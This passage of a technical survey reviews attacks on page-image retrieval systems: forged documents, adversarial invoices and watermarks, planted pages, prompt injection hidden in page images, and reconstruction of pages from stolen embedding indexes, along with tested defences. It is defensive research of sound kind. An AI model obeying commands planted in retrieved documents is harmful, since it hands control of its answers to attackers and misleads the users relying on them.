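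The study doesn't establish a general detection rate because it had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison. The researchers also work for a company that sells fraud detection. The edits left amounts unchanged, so the study doesn't show how often reviewers would catch a false total.

The tools edited the PDFs' text directly, so a parser and a page-image retriever would both receive the false name. But the original holder's name remained in the bookmarks of some pay stubs, and no reviewer mentioned it. A program that inspects the whole PDF could find it, but a rendered page image doesn't include bookmarks.

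Forging a document well enough to pass specialist checks is harder. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that image generators could copy the general look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. Most knowledge bases probably don't apply such checks to new files.

### Invoices that look correct but produce a false answer

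The attack that Pintore and colleagues call forgery changes a document's pixels so that a model gives the attacker's answer to a known question. A person reading one of their altered invoices still sees the original figures. The attack resembles the part of Shereen and colleagues' attack that targets generation, but it involves no retriever or other pages.

The researchers attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions from a page image without OCR. They tested the attacks on 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each. The attacker has the models' weights and can alter either the whole page or a small square in the bottom-right corner, where a stamp or logo might be.

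| Exact false answer to one question | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page altered | Almost 100% | Just under 80% |
| Corner square altered | Almost 100% | Under 20% |

Donut was harder to attack than Pix2Struct, even though whole-page attacks could change each colour value by up to 32 levels for Donut and only 8 for Pix2Struct. For attacks limited to a square in the corner, the limit was 96 levels for both models, enough to leave a visible patch.

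Controlling several answers on the same page was harder. Success against Donut fell close to zero with only two questions, while success against Pix2Struct fell more gradually. The false answers were phrases such as "No Answer" and "Unclear". Pintore and colleagues say the method would extend to false payment amounts, but they didn't test any.

They report little effect on answers to other questions about the same page, so an employee who tests an invoice with a different question might not find a problem. Those other answers would still have included errors, because both models were poor at reading these invoices even before the attack. Pix2Struct scored 51.27% and Donut 41.14%, on a scale where 100% means that every answer matches the correct text.

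A digital signature or checksum would not stop this attack if the supplier alters the invoice before issuing it, because such checks show only whether someone changed the file afterwards.

The study doesn't test retrieval, but this matters less when the attacker supplies a document that users would search for anyway. A supplier's invoice already contains the words that match a question about it, so the attacker may not need to improve its ranking, though the pixel changes could still lower it by accident. A bigger limitation is that the models are old and small, with 282 million and 176 million parameters, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a current generator.

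### Watermarks that disrupt reading

Han and colleagues start with a page that has the word "confidential" repeated across it in grey. They change only the pixels inside those letters, to make the vision encoder's output for the page as different as possible from its output for the clean page. The attacker doesn't need to know the question and doesn't choose the answer. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure was 26,761.

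The main test used 1,285 DocVQA pages. The table shows how often a watermark made a model fail on questions it had answered correctly from the clean page.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Random changes inside the letters | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Optimised changes inside the letters | 96.8% | 71.9% |

Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in about 98% of their ratings, with both ordinary and optimised watermarks. When the watermark was almost entirely on blank parts of the page, the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time against Qwen, so covering the text can't explain Qwen's failures. In the same test, the attack succeeded only 21.6% of the time against InternVL.

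The attack has practical limits. Each page needs its own optimisation, which took about 17 minutes on average for Qwen. Watermarks built for the larger InternVL model caused a 50.1% failure rate on a smaller InternVL model, but watermarks built for Qwen had little effect on InternVL, and vice versa. Shrinking pages so that neither side exceeded 1,280 pixels cut the attack's success rate from 97.6% to 16.6% against Qwen, and from 72.0% to 48.9% against InternVL. Optimising the watermark for several page sizes at once raised the rate against Qwen on the shrunken pages to 32.9%.

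Text pipelines can also fail on these watermarks. Han and colleagues attacked MinerU2.5, a parser that uses a vision-language model, on 1,651 pages. The difference between its output and the correct text, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from 0.064 with an ordinary watermark to 0.839 with an optimised one.

Most of the damage happened when the parser detected the page layout, before it read any words. In a test on 200 pages, the error was only 0.07 when the parser read the attacked image with the clean page's layout, but 0.84 when it read the clean image with the attacked page's layout. A parser that copies an existing text layer wouldn't depend on the image in this way.

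In page-image retrieval, this kind of watermark might hide a genuine page. It moves the encoder's output away from that of the clean page but not towards any query, so a retriever with a similar encoder could rank the page too low to return it. Recall on the affected pages would fall, but success@k wouldn't measure this because there is no planted page to find. Han and colleagues didn't test any retrievers, and the resizing results suggest that the effect would depend heavily on how the retriever prepares its images.

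### False images compared with false text

People and programs can inspect a false statement in a text passage, but what they can detect in an image depends on how the attacker changed it. The table's entries are inferred from how each attack works, and no study has tested all these checks side by side.

| Planted material | What a reader could notice | What a source check could reveal | What a text filter could catch |
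|---|---|---|---|
| False statement in a passage | The claim itself | A different statement in the original | The full claim |
| Edited photograph | The changed detail, if the reader knows the subject | A different detail in the original photograph | Only details mentioned in the caption |
| Forged figure on a page | The figure, and any contradiction elsewhere | A different figure in the issuer's record | The figure, if OCR reads it |
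| Invoice with altered pixels | An answer that doesn't match the page | Different pixels in a clean copy | Probably nothing on the page |
| Optimised watermark | A page that looks normal but gives wrong answers | Different pixels in a clean copy | Missing or garbled text, if the parser fails |

Liang and colleagues tested the same two text checks against several attacks. One check looked for attempts to manipulate the model, and the other compared claims with information on the web. Together they blocked every sample from PoisonedEye, which plants instructions as text, and many from PoisonedRAG. They blocked 22.8% of the edited photographs, for which they could examine only an automatic caption. The researchers don't report how many genuine captions the checks would block.

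The captions often missed the change because they described the whole scene. In a photograph of a rooster, for example, the captioning model's attention was spread over the whole bird, but a question about its toes directed attention to its feet. This weakness applies less to document pages, because OCR can give a filter all the legible text. A forged figure is therefore about as easy to check on a page as in a text passage.

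Web checks are also less useful for private documents. Liang and colleagues' checker accepted a claim unless it found clear evidence against it. It could look up the colour of a famous building, but it would probably accept a false figure from an unpublished report, whether the figure came from an image or from text.

Filters that examine the image can also miss fakes. TruFor, a forgery detector from 2023, blocked only 3.9% of Liang and colleagues' edited photographs. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer detectors on AI-recreated photographs of documents and ordinary scenes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of real images, one of the strongest detectors caught 72.7% of the ordinary scenes but only 59.4% of the documents. A single forged figure might be even harder to detect, because most of the page is genuine. Training on tampered documents may help.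 *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports scores between 73.3 and 90.5 out of 100 for its detector on five benchmarks of altered text images.

Some systems give the generator both an image and text, which may disagree if an attacker has changed only one of them. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave six open models conflicting pairs and degraded either the image or the text to make it harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of the six shifted away from degraded text more strongly than from a degraded image. On charts paired with written reports, all six shifted more strongly away from the degraded image. Builders therefore can't assume that a generator will follow the correct source when an attacker has changed the other.

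## Defences tested against planted pages

When Shereen and colleagues published their final paper in 2026, they knew of no defences designed for page-image RAG, so they tested three that researchers had already used with text. They tested these only against their own white-box attacks, not against readable false pages. The evidence for other defences comes from related tasks or is missing.

| Defence | Evidence for page-image RAG |
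|---|---|
| Retrieve five pages instead of one | Tested |
| Reword the question | Tested |
| Have a second model judge the answer | Tested |
| Resize or compress page images | Tested on another task |
| Search for known attack patterns | Tested on another task |
| Warn the generator about planted instructions | Tested on another task |
| Take a majority answer from separately read pages | Tested on text, only proposed for page images |
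| Compare image results with OCR text | Only proposed |

### Retrieving five pages instead of one

One defence is to give the generator five pages, so that a planted page competes with four others. Shereen and colleagues first tested this against planted pages optimised to be the only one retrieved. They then adapted the attack by optimising each planted page alongside four others, drawn at random from the attacker's sample of the knowledge base. The table shows how similar the generator's answers were to the attacker's, where 1 means identical.

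| | One page retrieved | Five pages retrieved | Five pages, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, one question | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| ColPali, one question | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| GME, one question | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| CLIP-L, all questions | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| ColPali, all questions | Unclear | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GME, all questions | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The adapted attack recovered much of its effect with CLIP-L but largely failed with ColPali and GME, where the best of its five attempts scored no higher than 0.09. The paper concludes that the defences it tested are ineffective, but in these results retrieving more pages was ineffective only with CLIP-L, the weakest of the three retrievers.

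The results don't show that the defence protects ColPali. When the system retrieved one page, the attack on a single question failed against ColPali even without the defence. For the universal attack, the paper reports a score of 0.98 for ColPali with one page, which conflicts with its retrieval results, where the planted page never ranked first. The defence most clearly helped GME. The score for the single-question attack fell from 0.56 to about zero and stayed there after the attack was adapted.

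Retrieving more pages also gives a planted page a better chance of reaching the generator. In the main test on a single question, ColPali ranked the planted page first in 40% to 60% of attempts and in the top five in 80% to 100%. The defence works only if the other pages weaken the planted page's influence enough to outweigh its greater chance of being retrieved.

The low scores call for caution because the researchers tested only one generator, SmolVLM, due to the computing required, and optimised each page for 250 steps, compared with 3,000 in Zhuang and colleagues' ranking attack. Longer optimisation might raise them. When SmolVLM received the adapted ColPali page alone, the average similarity was only 0.07, so the optimisation had mostly failed even without interference from other pages. The adapted GME page scored 0.81 alone, so it could still control the generator. The researchers don't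 report whether GME failed to retrieve it or whether the other four pages outweighed it.

Extra pages may help less against content that a person can see than against pixel attacks. In the test by Liang and colleagues, two extra images did little to weaken the effect of the edited photographs. The generator can still find the relevant visible evidence in an edited photograph when unrelated images are present. A pixel attack depends on precise numerical effects inside the model, which other pages may disturb more easily.

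### Rewording the question

An attacker optimises a planted page for particular question wordings, so rewording a question before the search might lower the page's rank. Shereen and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B paraphrase every question and searching with the paraphrases. They left the planted pages unchanged.

Paraphrasing made little difference with CLIP-L and GME. With ColPali, success@1 for a single targeted question fell from 60% to 20% for two of the three generators and from 40% to 20% for the third. Success@5 fell from 80–100% to 40–60%. Each rate comes from five attempts, so a drop from 60% to 20% means one page came first instead of three.

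MaxSim could explain why ColPali's results differed. It matches each word of the question separately, so a page optimised for "losses" may match "leakage" less well. A single embedding of the whole question should barely change when the question is paraphrased well. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The paper also reports that paraphrasing did not change the planted pages' effect on the answers, but its detailed results don't clearly support this. Several scores are lower than in the main test, and the two tests seem to use different false answers. A failed attack scores about 0.46 in the main test, where the false answers were on the subject of the question and so even a correct answer resembled them. A failed attack scores close to zero in the paraphrasing test, which may have used the fixed refusal from the universal attack.

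Rewording questions makes retrieval less accurate for ordinary users. Before any attack, ColPali ranked the right page first for 67% of the original questions about artificial intelligence and 61% of the paraphrases. GME's share fell from 58% to 51%. An attacker could also optimise a page for several wordings at once, as Chang and colleagues did with text, but nobody tried this in the page-image test.

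### Asking another model to judge the answer

The third defence passes the user's question, the retrieved page and the answer to a vision-language model acting as a judge. Shereen and colleagues asked the judge three yes-or-no questions: whether the page was relevant to the user's question, whether the answer agreed with the page, and whether the answer was relevant to the user's question. A score near 0 means the judge almost always answered no.

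| Judge's score for attacks on selected questions | Page relevant | Answer agrees with page | Answer relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SmolVLM | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

InternVL and Qwen rejected nearly every attack, including the universal ones. SmolVLM often accepted the page but was better at detecting an irrelevant answer, especially the universal attack's refusal, for which its score was 0.05. Attacks adapted to one judge defeated that judge but not the other two.

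The largest gap in this test is that it doesn't report how the judges scored genuine pages and answers. A judge that rejected everything would also score 0.00 in the table but would be useless. In one test in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, a judge model caught every scientific paper with planted instructions but also flagged every clean paper. In another test, on 17 real preprints with hidden instructions, a GPT-4o judge caught only 11 but raised no false alarms. Builders would have to measure both missed attacks and false alarms on their own documents.

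A judge of this kind also checks only whether the question, page and answer fit together, not whether the page is true. The pixel attacks started from irrelevant pages, so the mismatch was easy to see. A readable page that states a false figure for the Northern district could pass all three checks, because it would be relevant to a question about that figure and the generator's answer would agree with it.

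### Resizing and compressing page images

Processing an image before encoding it can remove some of an attacker's pixel changes. When software shrinks an image, it combines neighbouring pixels, so a change of +8 next to a change of −8 may cancel out. JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely, and many small pixel changes are part of that detail.

Shereen and colleagues didn't test this, so the best available figures still come from *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, which covers AI-written peer reviews, a task without retrieval. The table shows separately how resizing and compression affect the average rise in a paper's combined score, the sum of eight ratings, each from 1 to 10.

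| Attack on the figures | No processing | Resized | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 12.2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change | 9.6 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 |

Compression weakened each attack more than resizing did, but each attack kept most of its effect after either one. Han and colleagues' watermark attack lost much more of its effect when they shrank the pages, at least against Qwen2.5-VL. How much these defences help therefore depends on the attack, the model and the processing, and these figures can't be used to predict how often a planted page would still come first in a search.

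An attacker who knows what processing a company uses can account for it when optimising a planted page. Builders can't keep increasing image compression, because it damages small print and fine lines as well as the attacker's changes. A planted page that makes false claims in readable text would survive any processing that leaves genuine pages readable.

### Searching for known attacks

Another defence compares new documents with a library of known attacks. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* splits a paper into short passages and separate figures, embeds each one and finds those closest to a stored attack. A language model then checks whether the closest matches contain an instruction to the reviewer or merely discuss such attacks.

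The method found 92.9% of papers with planted text instructions without flagging any clean paper, and it found all 17 of the real preprints. It worked because it examined small pieces of each paper. A classifier that used one embedding for a paper's text and one for its figures caught none of the attacks, probably because a single sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long document.

For altered figures, the reported detection rate is 90.3%, but this result is less certain because the same comparison lists another classifier as 72.5% accurate even though it caught no attacks. The paper's description of its data implies that attacked papers made up two thirds of the test set, in which case a classifier that caught none could be at most one third accurate.

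A company could run this kind of search once, when it adds a document, so it wouldn't slow down each query. The search suits planted instructions, which tend to resemble one another. It is less suited to a page with a false figure, which contains no instruction, or a page optimised for one question, which may not resemble anything in the library.

Warning the model was much less effective. In the same study, a sentence telling the reviewing model to ignore hidden instructions lowered the attack's success rate by at most five percentage points. It also lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points.

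### Majority answers from separately read pages

A planted page can influence how the generator reads every other page in the same prompt. RobustRAG, a defence for text systems introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), prevents this by dividing the retrieved passages into groups. The generator answers the question once for each group, and a final step combines the answers. A false passage can therefore affect only its own group's answer.

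Suppose a system reads each page separately and counts the answers as votes. Before an attack, *v* pages support the right answer and none supports the attacker's. The attacker then plants *c* pages, and in the worst case each one pushes a supporting page out of the results. The right answer still wins if:

$$v-c>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v>2c$$

For the right answer to win the vote against one planted page, at least three genuine pages must support it. If three pages say that the Northern district lost 11.8% of its water and a planted page replaces one of them, the right answer wins two to one. If only two pages give the figure and one is replaced, the vote is tied.

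This is a serious limitation for document search, because many facts appear on only one page, as in one of the two collections that Shereen and colleagues attacked. They say that majority voting could easily detect a single planted page, but they didn't test it. Voting would probably stop the universal refusal if the other pages produced ordinary answers and the system could recognise that they agreed. A false answer would be much harder to outvote when only one page is relevant to the question.

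Combining written answers is also harder than counting votes, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* gives the example of a question about the highest mountain, where "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all valid. RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this. One collects the keywords that appear most often across the separate answers and uses them to write a final answer. The other averages the next-token probabilities from the separate readings.

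Reading five pages separately takes five runs of the generator. Running them in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Separate reading also makes it harder to answer questions that need two pages, such as comparing losses in two annual reports. Shereen and colleagues note that RobustRAG significantly reduced performance on clean data.

### Comparing page images with their OCR text

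A system could also search the page images and their OCR text separately and compare the results. If an attacker changes only the pixels of a page about office catering, its OCR text should still be about catering. If the page ranks first in an image search for water losses but 900th in a text search, the system could hold it for review.

This check can mistake genuine pages for planted ones, because both can produce the same pattern. The water company's consumption chart may rank highly as an image because of its shape, even though its text contains little more than month names. Builders choose page images partly to find such pages, so a strict filter would remove some of the benefit.

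OCR could also help against readable false pages, which print the user's question next to the false answer. Once OCR has extracted the words, the system could apply the filter Jung and colleagues tested on text, which removes documents that closely repeat the question. The filter would need exceptions for genuine FAQ pages, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the question out, as CamoDocs does. A forged figure would pass both checks, because the image and its text would contain the same false number.

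Giving the OCR text to the generator creates a different risk. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in 191 documents and gave the documents to six models as text or as page images. The commands told the model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format or replace the answer completely. The models had instructions to treat the documents as untrusted, and the test involved no retrieval.

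All six models obeyed the first two kinds of command less often in page images than in text, but the protection was uneven. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still obeyed 47% to 60% of them in images, and Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its answer in 78.0% of image tests, compared with 98.7% for text. When the attacker could try up to eight versions of a command, both models lost most of the advantage of images on the first two kinds.

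Liu and colleagues then ran OCR on page images containing the first two kinds of command and gave Qwen the transcripts. On 89 documents, Qwen obeyed 1.1% of the commands in the images, 41.8% in the OCR text and 71.0% in the original text. A cross-check that passes OCR text to the generator could therefore bring back an attack that the image had weakened. A cross-check can avoid giving the generator the transcript by comparing search rankings, or by having an ordinary program compare the numbers in two answers.

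Poor legibility doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the first two kinds of command from images, yet it followed far fewer of them. Lowering the resolution weakened the commands but also made ordinary answers worse. At the lowest resolution, Qwen's score on clean documents fell from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen's language model from using the positions that contained the command. For commands to add a marker, this cut the success rate from 90.6% to zero in text but only from 53.1% to 46.9% in images, because the vision encoder had already spread the command to other parts of the page. Blocking the whole page reduced the rate to zero. This suggests that a filter that finds a suspicious region should blank it out before encoding the page, or discard the page entirely.

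## Recovering pages from a stolen index

None of these defences would stop someone who copies the index. If the page images are stored with it, the thief can open them. Whether the embeddings alone reveal a page matters when a company keeps the images in safer storage and protects the index less, assuming that nobody can read a page from lists of numbers.

Liu and colleagues (not the team that tested planted commands) checked that assumption in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* by attacking retrievers that keep one embedding per patch. They know of no earlier study that did so.

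### Why the index may preserve text and layout

The main target was Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, which divided the test pages into 1,241 patches on average. On an A4 page divided this way, each patch covers roughly four characters on each of two lines of ten-point type, so the index stores 320 numbers for about eight characters. A single-vector retriever may store only 4,096 numbers for the entire page.

The order of the embeddings reveals where each patch was on the page, because the index lists them row by row from the top left. Each embedding probably reflects the letters in its patch as well as the general subject, because the retriever's underlying model, Qwen3-VL, learned to read from tens of millions of OCR examples.

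The thief in this study starts with little besides the stolen index. He can download public retrievers and documents, but he doesn't know which retriever the company uses, the shape of each page, or where the pages came from.

### How the attack redraws a page

The attacker first identifies the retriever. The number of values in each embedding and the number of embeddings per page rule out most of the 13 public candidates, leaving 2.8 on average. The attacker then encodes 2,000 public pages with each remaining candidate and picks the one whose embeddings come closest to the stolen ones. Different retrievers represent the same content with unrelated numbers, so the right one stands out. This method identified the correct retriever in all 26,000 tests, each using the index of a single page.

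Next, the attack infers the page's shape. An index of 1,260 embeddings could come from 42 rows of 30 patches, 45 rows of 28 or 30 rows of 42. Patches directly above and below each other tend to have similar embeddings, so the attack computes the average similarity between each embedding and the one *W* places later:

$$s(W)=\frac{1}{N-W}\sum_{i=1}^{N-W}\cos(c_i,c_{i+W})$$

*N* is the number of embeddings and *c*ᵢ is the *i*th one. If the page is 30 patches wide, the 31st embedding belongs to the patch directly below the first. The attack picks the highest-scoring width among those that give a plausible page, and this width was correct for 99.2% of pages.

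The last step generates an image from the embeddings. A model that predicted the page directly would blur every character it was unsure of. If the embeddings left open whether a digit was 3 or 8, its safest prediction would be an average of the two shapes. Liu and colleagues instead used flow matching, which turns random noise into an image in small steps. In training, the program mixes a compressed version of a real page, *x*₀, with noise, *x*₁. The model *v* sees the mixture and the page's embeddings *C*, and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the page:

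$$x_t=t\,x_0+(1-t)\,x_1,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t,t,C)-(x_0-x_1)\|^2$$

Suppose one value is 0.8 in the page and −0.4 in the noise. At *t* = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1, and the right direction, page minus noise, is 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2, or 0.8. With a stolen index, the model starts from pure noise and takes 50 steps. The text comes out sharp even where it is a guess, so a wrong digit can look as clear as a right one.

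Liu and colleagues trained the model on 682,818 public pages, which took about 23 hours on one H200 graphics processor. They attacked a store holding the 19,252 pages of ViDoRe v3's eight public datasets and redrew 2,000 of them, 250 from each dataset. Only eight of the 2,000 had a near-identical page in the training data, and leaving those out didn't change the results.

### Recovering the words and recognising the page

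The researchers measured leaks of content and of sensitive tokens. For content, they ran OCR on the original page and the redrawn page and calculated the share of the original's words that also appeared in the redrawn one. They did the same for sensitive tokens, which they defined as numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. This definition is crude because it includes the first word of many ordinary sentences.

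To test identity, they used each redrawn page as a query and checked whether its source ranked first among all 19,252 stored pages. A redrawn page can pass this test even when most of its text is unreadable, because the layout and half-formed letters may be enough to identify it. OCR recovered less than 10% of the words from 44 of the redrawn pages, but the source still ranked first for 75% of these pages.

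| Page compared with the original | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the stolen index | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Most similar training page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Drawn without the index | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Original, compressed and restored | 95.6% | 96.5% | 100% |

The 98.4% therefore mainly shows how much page-specific information survives, not that the attack recovered nearly everything on the page. Identification alone is also little use to a thief, because if he already has a copy of a document, he can encode it with the same retriever and look for a match in the store without redrawing anything. To make sure that the result didn't just reflect the retriever's own quirks, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a different retriever, and 97.7% of the sources still ranked first.

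The nearest-neighbour baseline in the second row returns the training page whose index is most similar to each stolen index. It measures how many words two pages of the same kind share anyway. About half of the 47.4% could in principle come from this overlap. On English annual reports, which reuse a lot of standard wording, the baseline reached 40.0% and the attack only 44.2%.

Word counts make the baseline look better than it is, though, because they ignore order. Turning the redrawn page's text into the original would take edits equal to 29% of its characters, compared with 86% for the most similar training page. The attack's lead is also wider on sensitive tokens, at 30 points, and a thief would want those most. The third row rules out the possibility that the image model invents plausible text that happens to match.

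In one of its best results, part of a statistical table that the researchers picked as an illustration, the attack recovered 59 of 60 numbers exactly and changed the other from 58 to 53. In a company filing, it recovered one registration number correctly but added a digit to another. A thief couldn't tell from a single image which numbers were correct. Reconstructing the page several times from different noise and keeping only the text that stays the same might help, but Liu and colleagues left this for later work.

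### Pooling and shuffling as protection

Two easy changes to the index might make the attack harder. Token pooling, which builders already use to save space, merges similar embeddings into averages. Shuffling stores a page's embeddings in random order, which doesn't affect search because MaxSim scores don't depend on order.

| Stored index | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first | Search quality kept |
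|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Pooled, factor 3 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| Pooled, factor 9 | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 97.8% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Shuffled, order restored | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% | 100% |

Both changes initially keep word recall far below the nearest-neighbour baseline, but an attacker can estimate the embeddings' positions because each one reflects its patch's surroundings, including roughly where the patch was on the page. The researchers trained a second model to predict every embedding's row and column, using public pages where the positions were known. They then used a standard matching algorithm to assign each embedding to one position. The predictions were off by 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns on average, and training took less than an hour.

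That was accurate enough to identify 93.5% of the pages but not to read them well. Word recall only matched the baseline, and whole lines often appeared at the wrong height. Sensitive tokens were still 6.6 points above the baseline, so the thief would learn some of the page's names and numbers. Liu and colleagues added small random errors to the true positions and confirmed that reading a page requires more precision than identifying it. Typical errors of one row and one column cut word recall almost in half, to 24.7%, but left identification at 95.1%.

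The same method doesn't work on a pooled index. A pooled embedding may combine blank patches from the top, middle and bottom of a page, so it has no single position to restore. The researchers didn't try to predict several positions for each embedding, and they describe the problem as open.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG systems, warns that an attack's low score against a defence may only mean that the attack is weak. The table suggests this could be the case here. Without restored positions, the attack did no better on the shuffled index, which still contains every embedding in full, than on the pooled ones. Pooling by 9 also protected the words no better than pooling by 3, although it discards far more detail. The image model may be bad at using embeddings whose positions it doesn't know, and a better model could recover more from both kinds of index.

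Pooling by a factor of 3 reduces search quality only slightly. Average nDCG@10 fell from 63.6 to 63.1, and to 62.3 with a factor of 9. The loss depends on the documents. With a factor of 9, scores fell by 5.2% on French financial filings but only 0.1% on physics slides. The larger factor brought no clear gain in privacy, so a builder who pools for privacy has little reason to go beyond 3.

### A second retriever

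Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on ColQwen3.5-4.5B, which has about 740 patches per page instead of 1,241. The redrawn pages ranked their source first 70.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the baseline. But they contained only 7.9% of the words, compared with 22.3% for the baseline, so the attack could identify most pages but recover little of their text. Restoring a shuffled index raised identification only from 0.6% to 11.2%.

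Part of the shortfall came from the page shapes, which the attack got right for only 79.5% of the pages. With the true shapes, identification rose to 81.8% and word recall to 9.4%. The smaller training set for this retriever didn't cause the shortfall, because a model trained on the same collections for the first retriever recovered 55.5% of the words. Lower resolution is a plausible cause, but the two retrievers differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't adjust the attack for the second one.

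Liu and colleagues attacked only two retrievers, both built on related Qwen models, so their results may not hold for page-image retrieval in general. They didn't test ColPali, which stores fewer numbers per patch, or the Nemotron model that led ViDoRe v3 in April, which stores far more. They also didn't try to invert an index from a retriever with private weights. A company that trains its own retriever might be harder to attack, since the image model built for one retriever produced unreadable pages from the other's index.

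Evidence is also lacking for single-vector retrievers such as DSE. The closest study, *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), used one embedding per photograph and identified the person 99% of the time. The program only had to choose among 158 known people, which is much easier than reconstructing a page of text.

### Recovering text from its embedding

Text pipelines have the same weakness, and researchers have studied it for longer. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced an attack called Vec2Text. It looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen embedding *e*:

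$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\,\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Here φ is the embedding model. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so one model makes a first guess from *e*. The attack embeds that guess, and a second model corrects it using the difference between the new embedding and *e*. In one example, about a German glass artist, the first guess had the right name but the wrong date and place of birth, and the fourth guess matched the original exactly. The thief needs access to the embedding model to check his guesses, but doesn't need its weights.

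| Embedding model | Text | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |

Exact recovery rates fall quickly as texts get longer, but partial recovery can still do harm. The attack recovered 89.2% of patients' full names from the clinical notes, though other researchers had already replaced the real names with invented ones. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the Wikipedia test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 94.0%. They also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI embeddings.

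Newer embedding models remain vulnerable. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that a lighter version of the attack exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using short texts of 60 to 80 characters. Vec2Text requires training new models for each embedding model it attacks. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers a text's key meaning without this training.

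The 92% and 47% figures measure different things, so they don't show that text embeddings leak twice as much as page images. The 92% is the share of passages recovered with every token correct, which is a stricter measure than the 47%, the share of words recovered from a page. The text attack also had the easier task, because its passages were only 32 tokens long and came from the same source as its training data. The page attack had to reproduce whole pages from unfamiliar collections, clearly enough for OCR to read them.

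A page index, however, stores more data relative to the amount of text. GTR-base has 768 numbers for 32 tokens, or 24 per token. A page index has about 397,000 numbers, or roughly a thousand per word on a 400-word page.

Results for longer passages are a little closer to the page test. On unfamiliar texts of about 127 tokens, Morris and colleagues scored between 52 and 65 out of 100 for token overlap, but Seputis and colleagues scored only 36 to 44 on four of the same collections. These scores are in the same general range as the page attack's word recall, though they also penalise invented words. Many text pipelines use even longer passages, which Morris and colleagues didn't test. A fair comparison would index the same documents both ways and count the names and numbers a thief recovers from each index. A BM25 index needs no such test because it lists the words of every passage in readable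 form.

### Access control, encryption and deletion

Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings like the text they came from, and Liu and colleagues recommend the same for embeddings of page images. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that restricting access to the documents isn't enough. The vector database needs its own permissions and network isolation. The list that links each vector to its source document should be stored elsewhere, because it would help a thief who can identify a page but not read it.

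According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), vector databases offer access control and encryption at rest. Encryption at rest makes stored files unreadable without a key, so it would protect a stolen backup that doesn't contain the key. But an ordinary database has to decrypt the vectors to search them, so this encryption gives little protection against the host's administrators or an intruder on the running server.

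Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, but systems differ in which numbers they encrypt. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) encrypts the user's query but not the document embeddings, so it wouldn't protect a stolen index. *PRAG* (2026) encrypts the document embeddings too. Even then, a server may be able to infer how the documents are related by tracking which parts of an index each query accesses, as *Protection Is Not One Event* reports.

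Stronger protection also increases the computation each query needs, according to *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026). Late interaction would probably need much more. Scoring a document with a single embedding takes one dot product, while scoring a page of 1,241 patches against a ten-token query takes 12,410 dot products, after which the system has to find the largest value for each token. The encryption scheme that GoldenRetriever and PRAG use can add and multiply but can only approximate a maximum. Liu and colleagues didn't test encrypted late interaction.

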